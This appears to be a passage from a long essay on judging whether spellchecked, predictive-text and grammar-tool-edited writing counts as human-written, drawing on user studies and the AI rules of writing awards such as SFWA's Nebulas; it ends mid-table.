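To avoid changing correct words, many programs replace a real word only if the alternative is much more probable, and some add a word to their dictionary when the user rejects a correction. Names remain difficult because new ones keep appearing. Language Log's *Cupertino Creep hits DC GOP* reports that Microsoft added "Osama" to its dictionary after the attacks of September 11, 2001, but had no reason to add "Obama" until he became prominent. Before it was added, spellcheckers gave "Osama" as their first suggestion for "Obama".

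It is also hard to say what counts as an error. *Detection is the central problem in real-word spelling correction* (Wilcox-O'Hearn, 2014) says that the distinction between a common misspelling and a spelling variation "may be philosophical". A novelist who spells a character's speech as it sounds has chosen the letters as well as the words, and a program that standardizes the spelling overrides her choice, even if both spellings count as the same word.

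Some changes go unnoticed. *Proofread* (2024), a paper on another Google keyboard feature, observes that fast typists like to keep their eyes on the keys without checking the words they have entered. Programs mark their corrections only briefly. In Google Docs, a dashed line appears under a corrected word and disappears as the writer continues typing (Google, 2020). Zhang and colleagues report that Gboard users change between 4.5% and 7% of words, but this figure cannot include mistakes the users never saw.

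Suppose that Clara never looked at her screen, and that a touring musician never looked at hers when "Tour" became "Your". Each could have rejected her phone's word but left it in without seeing it. Either both women approved their words or, if approval requires noticing, neither did. Yet "definitely" is clearly Clara's word, and "Your" is clearly not the musician's. The only difference is what each woman had decided to write before her phone changed it, so approval cannot be what makes "definitely" Clara's.

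Some unnoticed errors change a word's spelling but leave the writer's choice of word recognisable. The writer David Obuchowski told the *Journal*'s columnist that his iPhone changes "please" to "Pleaae", and that he had sent the misspelling more than 50 times.

### Whether spellcheckers have shrunk the vocabulary

A program that replaces "nowt" once changes one word in one writer's text. If programs did this to everyone, words and spellings might disappear from the written language. Petersen, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2011), in *Statistical Laws Governing Fluctuations in Word Use*, found a pattern that might reflect such an effect. They analysed over ten million distinct words in English, Spanish and Hebrew, from 1800 to 2008, using Google's scans of about 4% of the world's books. They counted different spellings, such as "color" and "colour", as different words.

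Petersen and colleagues worked out each word's typical level of use over its recorded life. They counted a word as born in the first year its use reached 5% of that level and as dead after the last such year. They then divided each year's births and deaths by the number of distinct words in that year's books to get a birth rate and a death rate. The death rate rose and the birth rate fell, and both trends intensified after the 1950s. They suggested stricter editing, word processors and automatic spellchecking as reasons.

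When Petersen and colleagues looked through the lists of dying words, they found mostly misspellings and meaningless misprints, as one would expect if spellcheckers mainly affect how words are spelled. Mazin, in an essay on autocorrect, takes the study to show that spellcheck was largely responsible for an accelerating death of English words, which is a much stronger claim than the evidence supports.

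The study also cannot isolate the effect of spellcheckers. It didn't compare books whose authors used them with books whose authors didn't, and the trends began to intensify decades before most authors had a word processor. Petersen and colleagues name scanning errors, which create false "words", as their main source of error. Recent books often reach Google as digital files, which contain fewer of these errors, and this alone could make misprints seem to die out. The definition of word death may add to the effect, because a rare word that happens to be missing from the last few years of data counts as dead even if it would have reappeared later. A better test would follow pairs of variant spellings, one that spellcheckers accept and one that they reject, from before spellcheckers became common until after.

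The study is weak evidence that spellcheckers have removed real words from English. It is better evidence that printed spelling has become more uniform, and spellcheckers are probably one of several reasons for that.

### What a judge has to accept

A judge who wants ordinary spellchecked text to pass should treat a corrected word as the writer's if it is the word she had already chosen. This is the third reading from the previous section, with words identified by what the writer meant instead of by their exact letters. Under this rule, "definitely" and "you're" for "your" count as the writer's words, but "Cupertino" and the "not" that replaced "nowt" do not.

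A writer's intention should matter only where a machine has changed the text. If Clara types "form" when she means "from" and no software changes it, the word is still clearly human-written, even though she didn't intend it.

On this view, the name of the tool doesn't determine whether the writer chose a word. Clara still chose the word if a modern language model restores the one she meant, but she didn't choose "Cupertino" if a simple spellchecker from 1995 put it in place of "cooperation". So a contest rule that permits "spellcheck" also permits the tool to replace some of the writer's words.

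Accepting spellchecked text as human-written also invites people to ask that other machine help be accepted. Mealey argues that chatbots belong to the same family of tools as spellcheck, and doesn't care whether a predictive model suggested a word as long as the word is meaningful. A judge can accept spellcheckers without accepting this view only by requiring that the writer had the word in mind before the machine produced it. Recognising a word as the right one on seeing it doesn't meet that requirement, even though the writer may sincerely say "that's what I meant" in both cases.

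A judge therefore needs evidence about what the writer had in mind. Suppose the notice had come out as "The committee will defiantly meet on Thursday". A committee can meet defiantly, so the sentence alone doesn't show whether Clara meant that word. A record showing that she typed "definately" would help a great deal, but the judge would still have to guess the intended word from those letters, as the spellchecker does. The formula assumes that she had a word in mind, so it can't be used to check whether she did.

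People find this kind of guess difficult too. When Church and Gale asked human judges to pick the intended word from the information their program had, the judges were extremely reluctant, but they became much more comfortable once they could see a line or two of the surrounding text. Someone judging Clara's notice should also consider what the committee had been told about meeting and how she usually writes. If a dozen of her old emails contain "definately" and none contain "defiantly", the word almost certainly came from the phone.

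## Judging text typed with a predictive keyboard

A spellchecker corrects a word the writer has already typed, at least roughly, but a predictive keyboard can offer a word before she has typed any of it, and sometimes before she has thought of it. Clara was about to type "gather" in her notice when she saw "meet" above the keys and tapped it instead.

### From a ranked list to a tap

Predictive text uses a language model to estimate how likely each possible next word is, given the words before it. *Predictive Text Encourages Predictable Writing* (Arnold, Chauncey and Gajos, 2020) describes a keyboard modelled on commercial phone keyboards. Before the writer starts a word, a bar above the keys shows the three most likely next words. If she types "m", it shows three likely words that begin with "m". The list changes after every tap, and she can ignore it and keep typing.

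Unlike a spellchecker, a predictive keyboard can suggest a word before the writer has typed any of its letters. At that point, it can rank the candidates only by how well they follow the earlier words. Suppose two people have each typed "The committee will definitely", and one means to write "gather" and the other "resign". Both will see the same three suggestions unless their keyboards have adapted to their past writing.

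To rank a phrase, a program multiplies the probabilities of its words, each given the words before it:

*P*(meet on Thursday) = *P*(meet) × *P*(on | meet) × *P*(Thursday | meet on)

There are too many possible phrases to score them all, so programs often use a shortcut called beam search, which keeps a small number of promising beginnings, extends each by one word, keeps the best results and repeats. In *The Impact of Multiple Parallel Phrase Suggestions on Email Input and Composition*, Buschek, Zürn and Eiband (2021) used beam search with GPT-2, an early OpenAI model that they had trained further on 236,206 emails from the energy company Enron. Their program listed up to six phrases of up to four words each, with the most likely at the top.

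Email programs usually show one longer suggestion in grey after the cursor. The writer presses Tab to accept it or keeps typing to dismiss it. Stuff gives the example of a program that responds to "Let" with "Let me know if you have any questions". *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024) reports that the web browsers Chrome and Edge also have autocomplete on by default. Suggestions have been getting longer. Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions* quotes Naaman as saying that Gmail now offers to write entire emails.

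### Words the writer had not settled on

Some taps raise no new problem. Clara had already chosen "will" when the keyboard suggested it, so the tap only saved her some typing. If she had typed "gath" and tapped "gather", the four letters would be good evidence that she had the word in mind.

"Meet" is harder to judge, because the keyboard suggested it when she had been going to write something else. Wang (2022), in *Press Tab to Accept*, makes the same distinction with a screenwriter who types "Can you call". If the program suggests "me back?", it has probably predicted what the writer was going to type anyway. If it suggests "me by my real name?", the writer may find the idea interesting and decide to see where it leads. Wang, who was head of AI at the plagiarism-detection company Turnitin, asks who is writing at that moment.

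A judge can ask which word the writer of a spellchecked text meant, but that question may have no answer when the text was typed with a predictive keyboard. Arnold and colleagues cite research suggesting that people weigh their words while producing a text, not beforehand, so a suggestion can appear while the writer is still choosing a word. If we credit writers only with words they had already settled on, a word suggested at that moment isn't the writer's, even if she might have reached it herself a second later.

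### What suggestions change on average

Several experiments have tested whether suggestions change what people write or merely help them write it faster. Arnold and colleagues asked 109 people to write short captions for 12 photographs. Each person wrote four captions with suggestions always visible, four with none, and four with suggestions that appeared only when the program was confident. The researchers balanced the order of the keyboards across participants so practice or tiredness wouldn't favour one of them.

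They called a word unpredictable if it would not have been among the program's three suggestions before the writer typed its first letter. They could apply this test to every caption, including those people wrote without suggestions. Captions averaged 6.7 unpredictable words without suggestions and 5.6 when suggestions were always visible, a difference of about 1.1 words (95% confidence interval 0.7 to 1.6).

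Arnold and colleagues suspect that some writers replaced a specific word with a suggested one, such as "hitter" with "man", and that others skipped a word. Someone about to type "green tennis court" may see "tennis" in the suggestion bar, tap it and leave out "green". The researchers found that 69% of the captions written without suggestions contained at least one place where the keyboard would have offered the word after the next one.

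Skipping is a problem for the causal rule, which applies only to the words in the text. The writer would have typed "tennis" anyway, so that word counts as hers, and the rule doesn't apply to "green" because she left it out. Every word of her caption can therefore pass even though the keyboard changed it.

Longer suggestions seem to have stronger effects. In a dissertation, Arnold (2020) found that phrase suggestions made people's writing even more predictable than single-word suggestions did. Agarwal and colleagues tested suggestions of up to ten words from OpenAI's GPT-4o with 60 people in India and 58 in the United States, randomly assigning each person to write with or without suggestions. They could not randomise the country, so any difference in how Indians and Americans responded may have causes other than culture, such as how comfortable people were writing in English.

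The participants wrote about a favourite food, a public figure and a festival, and drafted an email asking their boss for leave. The researchers measured how similar two essays were by converting each into a list of numbers representing its content and style, then comparing the lists. The average similarity between an Indian and an American essay on the same topic was 0.48 without suggestions and 0.54 with them, out of a maximum of 1. Suggestions moved Indian writers towards the Americans' unaided style more than they moved American writers towards the Indians'. The researchers also trained a program to tell the two countries' essays apart, and it was right for 90.6% of essays written without suggestions and 83.5% of those written with them.

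Essays can also become alike because one model gives the same phrases to many people. The Stanford Daily's *The great smoothing* (2026) describes a controlled experiment from 2024 in which Vishakh Padmakumar and He He compared argumentative essays by three groups. One group wrote unaided, one used GPT-3, and one used InstructGPT, a model that OpenAI had adjusted using human feedback. The InstructGPT essays were more alike than the others, while the GPT-3 essays were about as varied as the unaided ones. The overlap came from phrases InstructGPT supplied, such as "keep up with the news", and the parts people wrote themselves remained varied.

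Suggestions can also affect which side of an argument people take. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. They randomly assigned each person to write with no assistant, with one whose suggestions favoured social media, or with one whose suggestions opposed it. Both assistants were GPT-3 with hidden instructions. Separate judges labelled the opinion in each sentence. People with an assistant were about twice as likely as unaided writers to argue for the side the suggestions supported. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those who wrote with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of the unaided writers.

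These designs give good reason to attribute the average differences to the suggestions, but they don't show which words in a particular text would have been different without them. Each participant captioned a photograph only once, so nobody knows what the same person would have written with another keyboard. For example, someone who tapped the suggestion "man" might have typed that word anyway.

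Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge this limit. In the food task, the first dish their program suggested was always pizza or sushi. None of the 24 Indian participants who wrote unaided named sushi as their favourite, but sushi appeared in three essays by the 36 who had suggestions. Even if the suggestions had made no difference, all three sushi essays would have ended up in the larger group by luck about one time in five. A bigger experiment could rule out luck, but it couldn't show whether a given writer had loved sushi for years.

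### Whether accepting a suggestion is choosing it

Defenders of predictive text can point out that nobody has to accept a suggestion. On this view, the writer compares each suggestion with what she wants to say and accepts it only if it fits, so the word is her choice.

This defence has some force in Clara's case. If she had ignored the bar, her notice would contain "gather" instead of "meet", so her tap and the suggestion are both causes of the word "meet". A judge who requires only that a person had some part in choosing each word can count "meet" as hers.

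The low acceptance rate for suggestions also seems to support the defence. In Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, the 65 people who had suggestions saw 12,015 and accepted 1,476, or 12.3%. Buschek and colleagues had 156 people write four emails each, with zero, one, three or six phrases on offer at a time, in an order balanced across participants. People accepted a phrase from 14.8% of the lists they saw.

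Writers are also selective about which suggestions they accept. In the social media experiment, participants who probably already shared the assistant's opinion accepted more of its text. In *When Stereotypes GTG*, Baumler and Daumé (2024) studied 414 people writing with word-level suggestions and found that stereotypical suggestions biased their texts, while suggestions that went against stereotypes had no reliable effect. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) reports that writers rely less on an AI when it is presented as having values.

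A low acceptance rate doesn't show that people considered and rejected the other suggestions. In Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, 68.8% of the suggestions people didn't accept disappeared within half a second because the writer kept typing, which is hardly enough time to read ten words. Excluding those, people accepted about 31% of suggestions. Text written with a low acceptance rate can also be largely machine-written, because one press of Tab can add ten words. On average, suggestions supplied 53% of the characters in the Indian participants' essays and 42% in the Americans'.

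The time people spend looking at suggestions is better evidence of deliberation. In Buschek and colleagues' study, people who accepted a phrase took 2.4 seconds on average when the program offered one, 4.0 seconds when it offered three and 5.5 seconds when it offered six. That is long enough to read and compare a few short phrases. They picked phrases near the top of the list more often, but the program put the most likely phrases there. We therefore can't tell whether people chose them for their position or because they fitted better.

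Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026), in *Reactive Writers*, analyzed 1,291 of the sessions from the social media experiment. Participants who had an assistant spent about 250 seconds writing, with suggestions on screen for about 110 seconds. Some of that time was ordinary thinking, since suggestions appeared only when people paused. The researchers calculated that suggestions would have been visible for 72 seconds if they had appeared during the unaided writers' pauses. They conclude that participants with an assistant spent at least another 37 to 42 seconds evaluating the suggestions.

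So people do look at suggestions, but perhaps not to find the right word. Bhat and colleagues also interviewed 19 people, showing each a replay of a session with an opinionated assistant. Many said they checked whether they agreed with a suggestion, and some accepted anything that didn't contradict their argument. One said of the accepted sentences that "they weren't things that I would have written myself specifically". Another read the first few suggestions in full, came to trust the assistant, and began pressing Tab before reading to the end.

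Agreeing with a sentence is different from choosing its words. Clara had another word in mind, so she chose between two words when she tapped. Someone who has nothing in mind and accepts a sentence because it is true has only decided to include it. That decision, like Ben's prompt, explains why the text makes its point but not why it uses those words.

### Suggestions that people refuse

There is some evidence that suggestions can affect a text even if the writer refuses them all. One of Bhat and colleagues' interviewees disliked the assistant's praise of social media so much that they wanted to argue against it. In the 1,291 sessions, each extra suggestion on a topic was associated with about two more words on that topic that the participant had typed without help.

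That last figure probably overstates the influence. The assistant's suggestions depend on what the writer has typed so far, so a person already writing about bullying will see more suggestions about bullying. Bhat and colleagues say their work isn't strictly causal.

A larger study tested influence on opinions more directly. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes two experiments by Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues with 2,582 participants. In one, 1,485 people wrote about standardised tests in schools. Some wrote unaided, some had an assistant that favoured the tests, and some first read a list of the assistant's arguments. On a five-point attitude scale, those with the assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its position than the unaided writers, while reading the list had a weaker effect.

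About 30% of the people who had the assistant accepted none of its words, and Dolan reports that their attitudes shifted too. Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write* also reports this. This finding is less secure than the rest because these people chose to accept nothing and may have differed from the others to begin with. In the second experiment, the researchers measured 1,097 people's opinions weeks in advance and again found a shift towards the assistant's side. Warning people that the assistant was biased did not reduce the shift.

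Influencing a writer's opinions is different from choosing her words, though. If someone refuses a suggestion and writes a rebuttal to it, the program prompted the subject but she chose the wording, which is the reverse of Ben's position. Her words should pass the causal rule. They would all fail if we asked literally whether she would have written them without the machine, because she would have had nothing to rebut. It is better to ask who or what chose each word for its place, as with words that people have learned from chatbots.

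Padmakumar and He's result suggests that a corpus builder could delete the accepted phrases and keep the rest as varied human text. But if refused suggestions steer what people write about, that text may still lean towards topics the assistant often proposes.

### From one word to a whole paragraph

Suppose that Clara has typed "The committee will definitely" and her software offers one of these continuations:

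- "meet"
- "meet on Thursday"
- "meet on Thursday to discuss the revised budget"
- the rest of that sentence, followed by a paragraph about the agenda and how to send apologies

In every case she reads the suggestion, agrees with every word and presses one key. But when the suggestion is a paragraph, she is doing almost what Ben did, with her first four words as the prompt.

It is hard to say when she should have stopped accepting the keyboard's suggestions. If accepting one word is harmless, accepting a second seems harmless too, and so on to the end of the paragraph. Wang asks whether it is cheating to submit a paper that is 30% AI-assisted, or one that is 60% AI-assisted. Neither percentage marks a clear change, so a limit of that kind would be a convention.

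Habit strongly affects which tools people accept. In Scientific American's *What Humans Lose When AI Writes for Us*, the linguist Naomi Baron says that we "domesticate" technology, and that we now take spellcheck, autocomplete and predictive texting for granted. She leaves open how far we will do the same with programs that write whole documents. The English professor who wrote the article in Stuff goes further, arguing that there has never been a clear line between human expression and machine-generated text. But even without a clear line, accepting a suggested word differs from having a program write a paragraph in at least two ways.

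A predictive keyboard may suggest words the writer already had in mind. In a study by Arnold and colleagues, the keyboard's first suggestion was right for 46% of words in photo captions. If each prediction were independent, the keyboard would match two intended words in a row 21% of the time, five words 2% of the time, and ten words about once in 2,400 attempts. Real predictions aren't independent, newer models predict better, and few people plan ten words ahead. Still, the longer a suggestion is, the less likely it is to match what the writer had already decided to write.

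The length of a suggestion is only evidence about whose words it contains. A person who ends every email with "Let me know if you have any questions" has the whole sentence ready when she types "Let", so the seven words that the program adds are as much hers as "will" is Clara's.

The other change is in how much of the wording the writer's decisions determine. *Interaction-Required Suggestions for Control, Ownership, and Awareness in Human-AI Co-Writing* (2025) describes a design in which a writer builds a chatbot's answer by choosing from three suggestions at each step. At one point she chooses "presents" over "revolutionized" and "is". If she chose among three words at each of 12 steps, she could produce any of 531,441 sequences, whereas if she were given a 12-word sentence all at once, she could only accept or reject it. The program suggests every word in both cases, but her choices determine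 far more of the wording in the first.

Counting key presses won't show how many decisions a writer made. Jakesch and colleagues' assistant displayed whole sentences but added only one word for each press of Tab, while Agarwal and colleagues' program added up to ten. Someone who decides to take a ten-word sentence makes one decision, whether she has to press Tab once or ten times. However, *Suggestion Lists vs. Continuous Generation* (2022) reports that the choice between those two designs on phones affects the length and wording of what people write.

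The only sharp distinction is whether the writer had decided on the words before the program offered them. That depends on what she was thinking, not on convention. But it separates "will" from "meet" even though each is a single word, so it can't be used to set a limit on how many words she may accept. Once she starts accepting words she hadn't already decided on, the differences are only of degree.

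Judges will still need conventions, because a strict rule against suggestions would exclude too much. In Buschek and colleagues' study, 88% of the emails written with suggestions available contained at least one. A prize jury could reasonably allow single-word suggestions and forbid longer ones, on the grounds that a long suggestion is rarely what the entrant was about to write. The jury would have to accept that some permitted words, like "meet", came from the keyboard rather than the entrant.

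The jury wouldn't learn much from knowing that an entrant had suggestions switched on. In the social media experiment, about a quarter of the people with an assistant accepted nothing from it, and one in ten took more than three-quarters of their post from it. A keystroke log could show which words an entrant tapped, but Clara's log wouldn't include "gather", because she never started typing it.

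## Judging text revised by a grammar tool

Text revised by a grammar tool is easier to judge than a word tapped on a predictive keyboard, because the tool works on a sentence the writer has already written. Anyone with both versions can count the words that changed. But the same product may correct a comma or replace a whole paragraph, and people call both "checking the grammar."

### One sentence and three kinds of help

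Suppose Elena is writing a story in her second language and types this sentence of 16 words:

> When the ship come back to home, nobody on the the dock was remembering her name.

The oldest kind of grammar checker works through a list of rules that people wrote by hand. One rule might look for the same word twice in a row, and another for "a" before a vowel sound. The checker flags "the the" and offers to delete one of them. It may well miss the error in "the ship come" if its rules look only at neighbouring words, because the same words are correct in "I watched the ship come back".

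Other checkers use a model trained on sentences with errors, each paired with a person's correction. Researchers at Grammarly, which makes a popular writing assistant, published one called GECToR in 2020. It gives each word a label, such as "keep", "delete", "replace with this word" or "change the verb form", and applies the labels rather than composing a new sentence. Then it repeats the process on the result, since one correction can make another necessary. A model like this might produce "When the ship came back home, nobody on the dock remembered her name."

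Many products now also have a button marked "rewrite" or "improve". Pressing it sends the sentence to a language model with an instruction, and the model generates a sentence as it would answer any other prompt. It can reuse Elena's words but doesn't have to. The result might be "By the time the ship finally returned, no one on the dock could recall her name."

| Kind of help | Words kept | Words changed in form | Words removed | New words | Length of result |
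|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rules | 15 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 15 |
| Minimal correction | 11 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 13 |
| Rewriting | 7 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 16 |

After the minimal correction, the words are still Elena's. She chose the verbs "come" and "remember", and the tool only put them into the right tense, much as the phone corrected the spelling of "definitely". This assumes that the tense was a mistake and not the way her narrator talks.

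More than half of the rewritten sentence is not hers. "Finally" suggests a long wait that she never mentioned, the tool dropped "home", and being unable to recall a name is slightly different from not remembering it. She may prefer the new version, and she can approve all of it with one click, but she had chosen only seven of its words.

Even minimal correction can require the tool to choose a word. If Elena had typed "When ship came back", the tool would have had to insert an article, and "the ship" and "a ship" differ in meaning. Inserting a word that English requires, like the "on" before "Thursday" in Clara's notice, is close to correcting spelling. But when grammar allows two words and the program picks one, it has made a small word choice. Second-language writers often need help with these words.

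### Asking a language model only to correct grammar

A writer can also paste her text into a chatbot and ask it to fix the grammar and nothing else. Whether it obeys is something researchers can measure, by comparing its edits with those a human corrector made to the same sentences. Precision, *P*, is the share of the program's edits that the human also made. Recall, *R*, is the share of the human's edits that the program made. The usual score, called F0.5, combines them but gives more weight to precision, so that it penalises needless changes:

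*F* = 1.25 × *P* × *R* / (0.25 × *P* + *R*)

Suppose a human corrector makes the four edits that turn Elena's sentence into the minimal correction. The hand-written rules make one of these edits and no others, so their precision is 100%, their recall is 25% and their score is about 0.63. The rewrite replaces four phrases and deletes the extra "the". Only the deletion matches the corrector's edits, so the rewrite's precision is 20%, its recall is 25% and its score is about 0.21. The rewrite scores lower even though it is grammatical and the rules left three errors in place. On this measure, a tool can score low for changing more than necessary as well as for producing bad English.

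In 2023 Haoran Wu and colleagues used this score to compare ChatGPT with Grammarly and GECToR on a standard set of learners' sentences, and ChatGPT did worse than both. People who examined the corrections found that ChatGPT missed fewer errors but made more unnecessary changes, often rephrasing or restructuring a sentence that needed only a small repair. Tao Fang and colleagues also found that year that ChatGPT was very good at detecting errors and wrote fluent sentences, but didn't keep to minimal edits.

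Both groups tested early versions of ChatGPT, and newer models may be better at leaving the rest of a sentence alone. The score is also a little unfair, because it counts a reasonable edit as wrong if the human corrector did not make it. Still, an entrant can truthfully say "I only asked it to fix the grammar" even if the tool changed more than that, so a judge would have to compare the versions before and after.

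### Why a list of permitted tools doesn't work

An organiser can't avoid these judgements by allowing Grammarly or Microsoft Word and forbidding chatbots, because a writer can get any of the three versions of Elena's sentence within one word processor. Somebody who asks a chatbot to point out doubled words, and deletes them herself, would break the rule even though she kept every other word.

The list would also go out of date. *Emerging Tech Resources*, a page by a committee of the Science Fiction and Fantasy Writers Association, points out that software companies regularly add features with little warning. A rule that permits a named word processor may therefore permit something quite different after the next update.

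Banning a technology instead of a product has the opposite problem. A hand-written rule and a language model can insert the same comma in the same place, producing identical texts in which the writer played the same part, but a ban on language models excludes only one of them. Few writers know which technology their checker used for a particular comma.

### The Nebula Awards

SFWA ran into these problems in December 2025, when it tried to write a rule about language models for the Nebula Awards. Its members nominate works and vote on the winners of the Nebulas, which are among the best-known prizes in science fiction and fantasy. According to SFWA's *Board Votes and Official Announcements*, the board had approved new rules on 29 October without opposition.

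The association's president, Kate Ristau, announced the rules on the morning of 19 December in SFWA's *On the Nebula Awards Rules for Our Current Nominations Cycle* (2025). One rule made works ineligible if they were "wholly written using generative large language model (LLM) tools". Another required authors who had used such a model "at any point during the writing process" to disclose this when accepting a nomination, and the final ballot would tell voters how they had used it. Anthony Eichenlaub, the vice president, summed up the thinking behind the rules in general as "Trust the voters."

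Members objected at once. Sanford (2025) pointed out in *SFWA changes Nebula Award rules to allow partial LLM usage* that someone could have a model produce an entire story, change a few words, and enter it as no longer "wholly" machine-written. By the same reasoning, Ben's letter of remorse would become eligible as soon as he replaced "sorry" with "ashamed". Sanford also thought that disclosure on the ballot came too late, since a partly machine-written finalist would already have taken a place from a story by a human.

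The loophole is common. TV Technology's *Television Critics Association Revises Bylaws to Address AI* (2026) reports that the association voted that year to let members use industry-standard tools but bar them from publishing work "produced entirely by generative AI". Taken literally, the ban also stops applying once somebody edits a sentence.

SFWA backed down within hours. *Amended Rules for the Nebula Awards* (Ristau, 2025) gives the old and new texts side by side. The new one excludes works written "either wholly or partially" by language-model tools. Authors who used a language model at any point in the writing must still disclose it, but the disclosure rule now ends "and those works will be disqualified".

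The change to the disclosure rule matters more than the change from "wholly" to "wholly or partially". The disclosure rule covers every work that a language model partly wrote, since the writing involved using one, but it also covers works in which every word is the author's. For example, a novelist who asks a chatbot when the microprocessor was invented, and then writes the scene alone, is disqualified from the Nebulas despite completely satisfying the causal rule. Yet a novelist remains eligible if an old spellchecker turned "cooperation" into "Cupertino", which a strict version of the causal rule would not allow.

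On 22 December SFWA's board apologised. It said that its attempt to inform voters about the many ways language models now enter writing had "actually made things worse", and asked for examples of what people were seeing. It did not restore the first text or soften the second. By late January more than 1,900 people had answered its survey, and many members had asked for guidance on what to nominate, according to SFWA's *Updates from the Board on AI* (2026).

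#### Objections to the stricter text

Later objections were that the Nebula Awards' rule on AI was too strict. Bernoff, in *Moral panic over AI at the Nebula Awards*, argued that it made anyone who used Grammarly officially ineligible. He agreed that machine-written prose shouldn't win awards, but gave examples of AI use that he thought nobody would want to punish. In one, a writer asks the chatbot Claude to find her verbal mannerisms so that she can decide whether to remove them. In another, a writer uses no AI, but her editor does, and she accepts some of the editor's suggestions. Holloway, in *Nebula Awards’ AI Policy Sparks Debate on Authorship and Process*, reported a fear that almost every work would be ineligible if authors told the truth, because the rule might cover even spellchecking.

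The longest objection was an open letter by the writer Erin Underwood. She noted that Word and Gmail have AI built in, that people use Grammarly and Microsoft's Copilot to proofread and edit, and that editors and assistants who work on an author's file use these tools too. She wanted rules that distinguish between kinds of use and don't penalise authors for accidental use.

The novelist Chuck Wendig answered her in *My Open Letter to That Open Letter About AI in Writing* (terribleminds, 2025). He conceded that companies push AI into software without asking, and that this raises reasonable questions about awards. But he said that writers can usually turn the features off, and that he had gone back to a version of Word without them. He worried more that people would use each reasonable exception to argue for the next.

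Other critics doubted that SFWA could enforce the rule. Friedman (2025), who reports on publishing, calls such policies "punitive transparency", because they invite people to lie if they think they won't be caught. An honest author risked losing some votes under the first text, but under the second she is certain to lose her nomination, while a dishonest one loses nothing unless somebody finds out. Kevin McLaughlin, president of the authors' group NINC, called the rule "purely performative" for this reason. Even Sanford, who had demanded a stricter rule, warned against a witch hunt in which readers dissect every story for minor uses.

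Relying on authors to disclose their use of a tool is a particularly serious problem for a rule about grammar checkers. Unlike an author who knows she is hiding that a chatbot wrote her novel, one who accepted 40 corrections in Word may honestly not know whether she has anything to disclose.

#### Where the rule stands

In its *Nebula Awards Finalist Announcement* (2026), published in March, SFWA marked seven finalists as provisional because it was still waiting for their acceptance and their answer about language models. Six were films or television productions, and one was a video game. Many people work on a film or television series, and any one of them would struggle to answer for everyone who had worked on the script.

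In August 2026, a page by Ristau on the awards' website still carried the December wording, which doesn't mention grammar checkers. The committee's resources page does, and it is more lenient than a literal reading of the rule. It says that proofreading for spelling, grammar and punctuation is "not considered problematic" unless it replaces human sentences with substantial machine output. If a tool suggests a different spelling or verb tense, the text remains what the committee calls "AI-supported". But if AI-generated words or phrases appear in the published version, the text is "AI-edited", which disqualifies it from the Nebulas.

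By these definitions, Elena could accept the minimal correction, which changes two verb forms, but not the rewrite. Clara's notice would count as AI-edited because one word, "discuss", came from the grammar tool.

The committee's line is close to the reading of the causal rule under which the test is whether a word would have stood without the machines. However, SFWA offers the categories as a framework for further discussion, not as the rule itself. It also says that using AI to plan a work is still under discussion for its "no AI" declarations. But the amended rule appears to exclude any use during the writing, so a cautious author has to follow that stricter text.

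### How other rules treat the same edits

The Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, licenses a "Human Authored" mark that authors can print on their books. Its *Human Authored FAQ* allows a *de minimis* (trifling) amount of AI text. Authors may use grammar and spelling tools that make changes "at the word level", but may not use AI to rewrite full sentences. The Guild also rules out tools that add text or appreciably change it, rather than merely correcting errors.

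These two explanations differ on synonyms. Replacing "talk about" with "discuss" is a word-level change, but it corrects no error. One such change in a novel is surely trivial, but the Guild gives no number, and 1% of a 90,000-word novel is 900 words. Those could be scattered synonyms or one complete scene written by a chatbot, and the percentage would be the same.

The Guild has become stricter about the use of AI before the writing starts. Authors Guild's *AG Launches Human Authored Certification to Preserve Authenticity in Literature*, which announced the mark in January 2025, said that using AI for research or brainstorming did not disqualify a book. In its current guidance, the Guild accepts brainstorming and outlining only "at a very high level" and says that developing characters and plot with AI is outside the spirit of the mark. The Scholastic Art and Writing Awards, by contrast,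 allow AI only for early work such as brainstorming and outlining, according to Qazinform's *Nebula Awards tighten rules after AI controversy*. The causal rule allows brainstorming with AI as long as the writer chooses the words afterwards.

Article 50(2) of the European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide AI systems, not writers, to mark the text their systems generate or manipulate in a form that machines can detect. The article exempts systems to the extent that they "perform an assistive function for standard editing" or don't substantially alter the user's input or its meaning. The European Commission has also had experts draw up a voluntary code of practice on marking and labelling.

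A corrected comma clearly falls under the exemption, and a synonym probably does. A rewritten paragraph is a less clear case, because a good paraphrase changes nearly all of the input but keeps its meaning. A provider could argue that this is standard editing. If regulators accepted that, paraphrased paragraphs would carry no mark, and a corpus builder who relied on the marks to remove machine text would keep them. The causal rule would exclude these paragraphs even though their meaning is unchanged, because the tool chose the words.

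Another paragraph of the same article requires publishers to disclose AI-generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a human has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. This exception is close to the interpretation of the causal rule that treats approval as enough.

In 2023, Amazon's self-publishing service, Kindle Direct Publishing, began classifying text by who wrote the first version. If an AI tool created the words, the text is "AI-generated", even if the author edited it heavily. If the author wrote the text and used AI to edit, refine or check it, the text is "AI-assisted". Authors have to tell Amazon about AI-generated text but not about AI-assisted text.

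Under this definition, the order of events can matter more than the words. Elena typed a clumsy sentence and had a model rewrite it, so the result is AI-assisted. If a model had written the sentence first and she had then added seven words of her own, the result would be AI-generated, even though the proportions of human and machine wording would be the same. She could write a novel and have a model rewrite every sentence without having to tell Amazon.

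The Society of Children's Book Writers and Illustrators (SCBWI) takes the strictest approach. Additions made in September 2026 to its *Generative AI Policy* (2023) bar members from using generative AI to "generate, rewrite, illustrate, or alter any portion of work" they submit to its awards and events. Members must tick a box to confirm that they have complied. "Alter any portion" would cover even a comma supplied by generative AI. But the policy's opening statement opposes "text-prompted" generative AI, which may not describe a checker that underlines mistakes without being asked.

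The table applies each rule to a comma fix, to a synonym such as Clara's "discuss", and to a paragraph that the writer drafted and a language model rewrote.

| Rule | Comma fix | Synonym | Rewritten paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|
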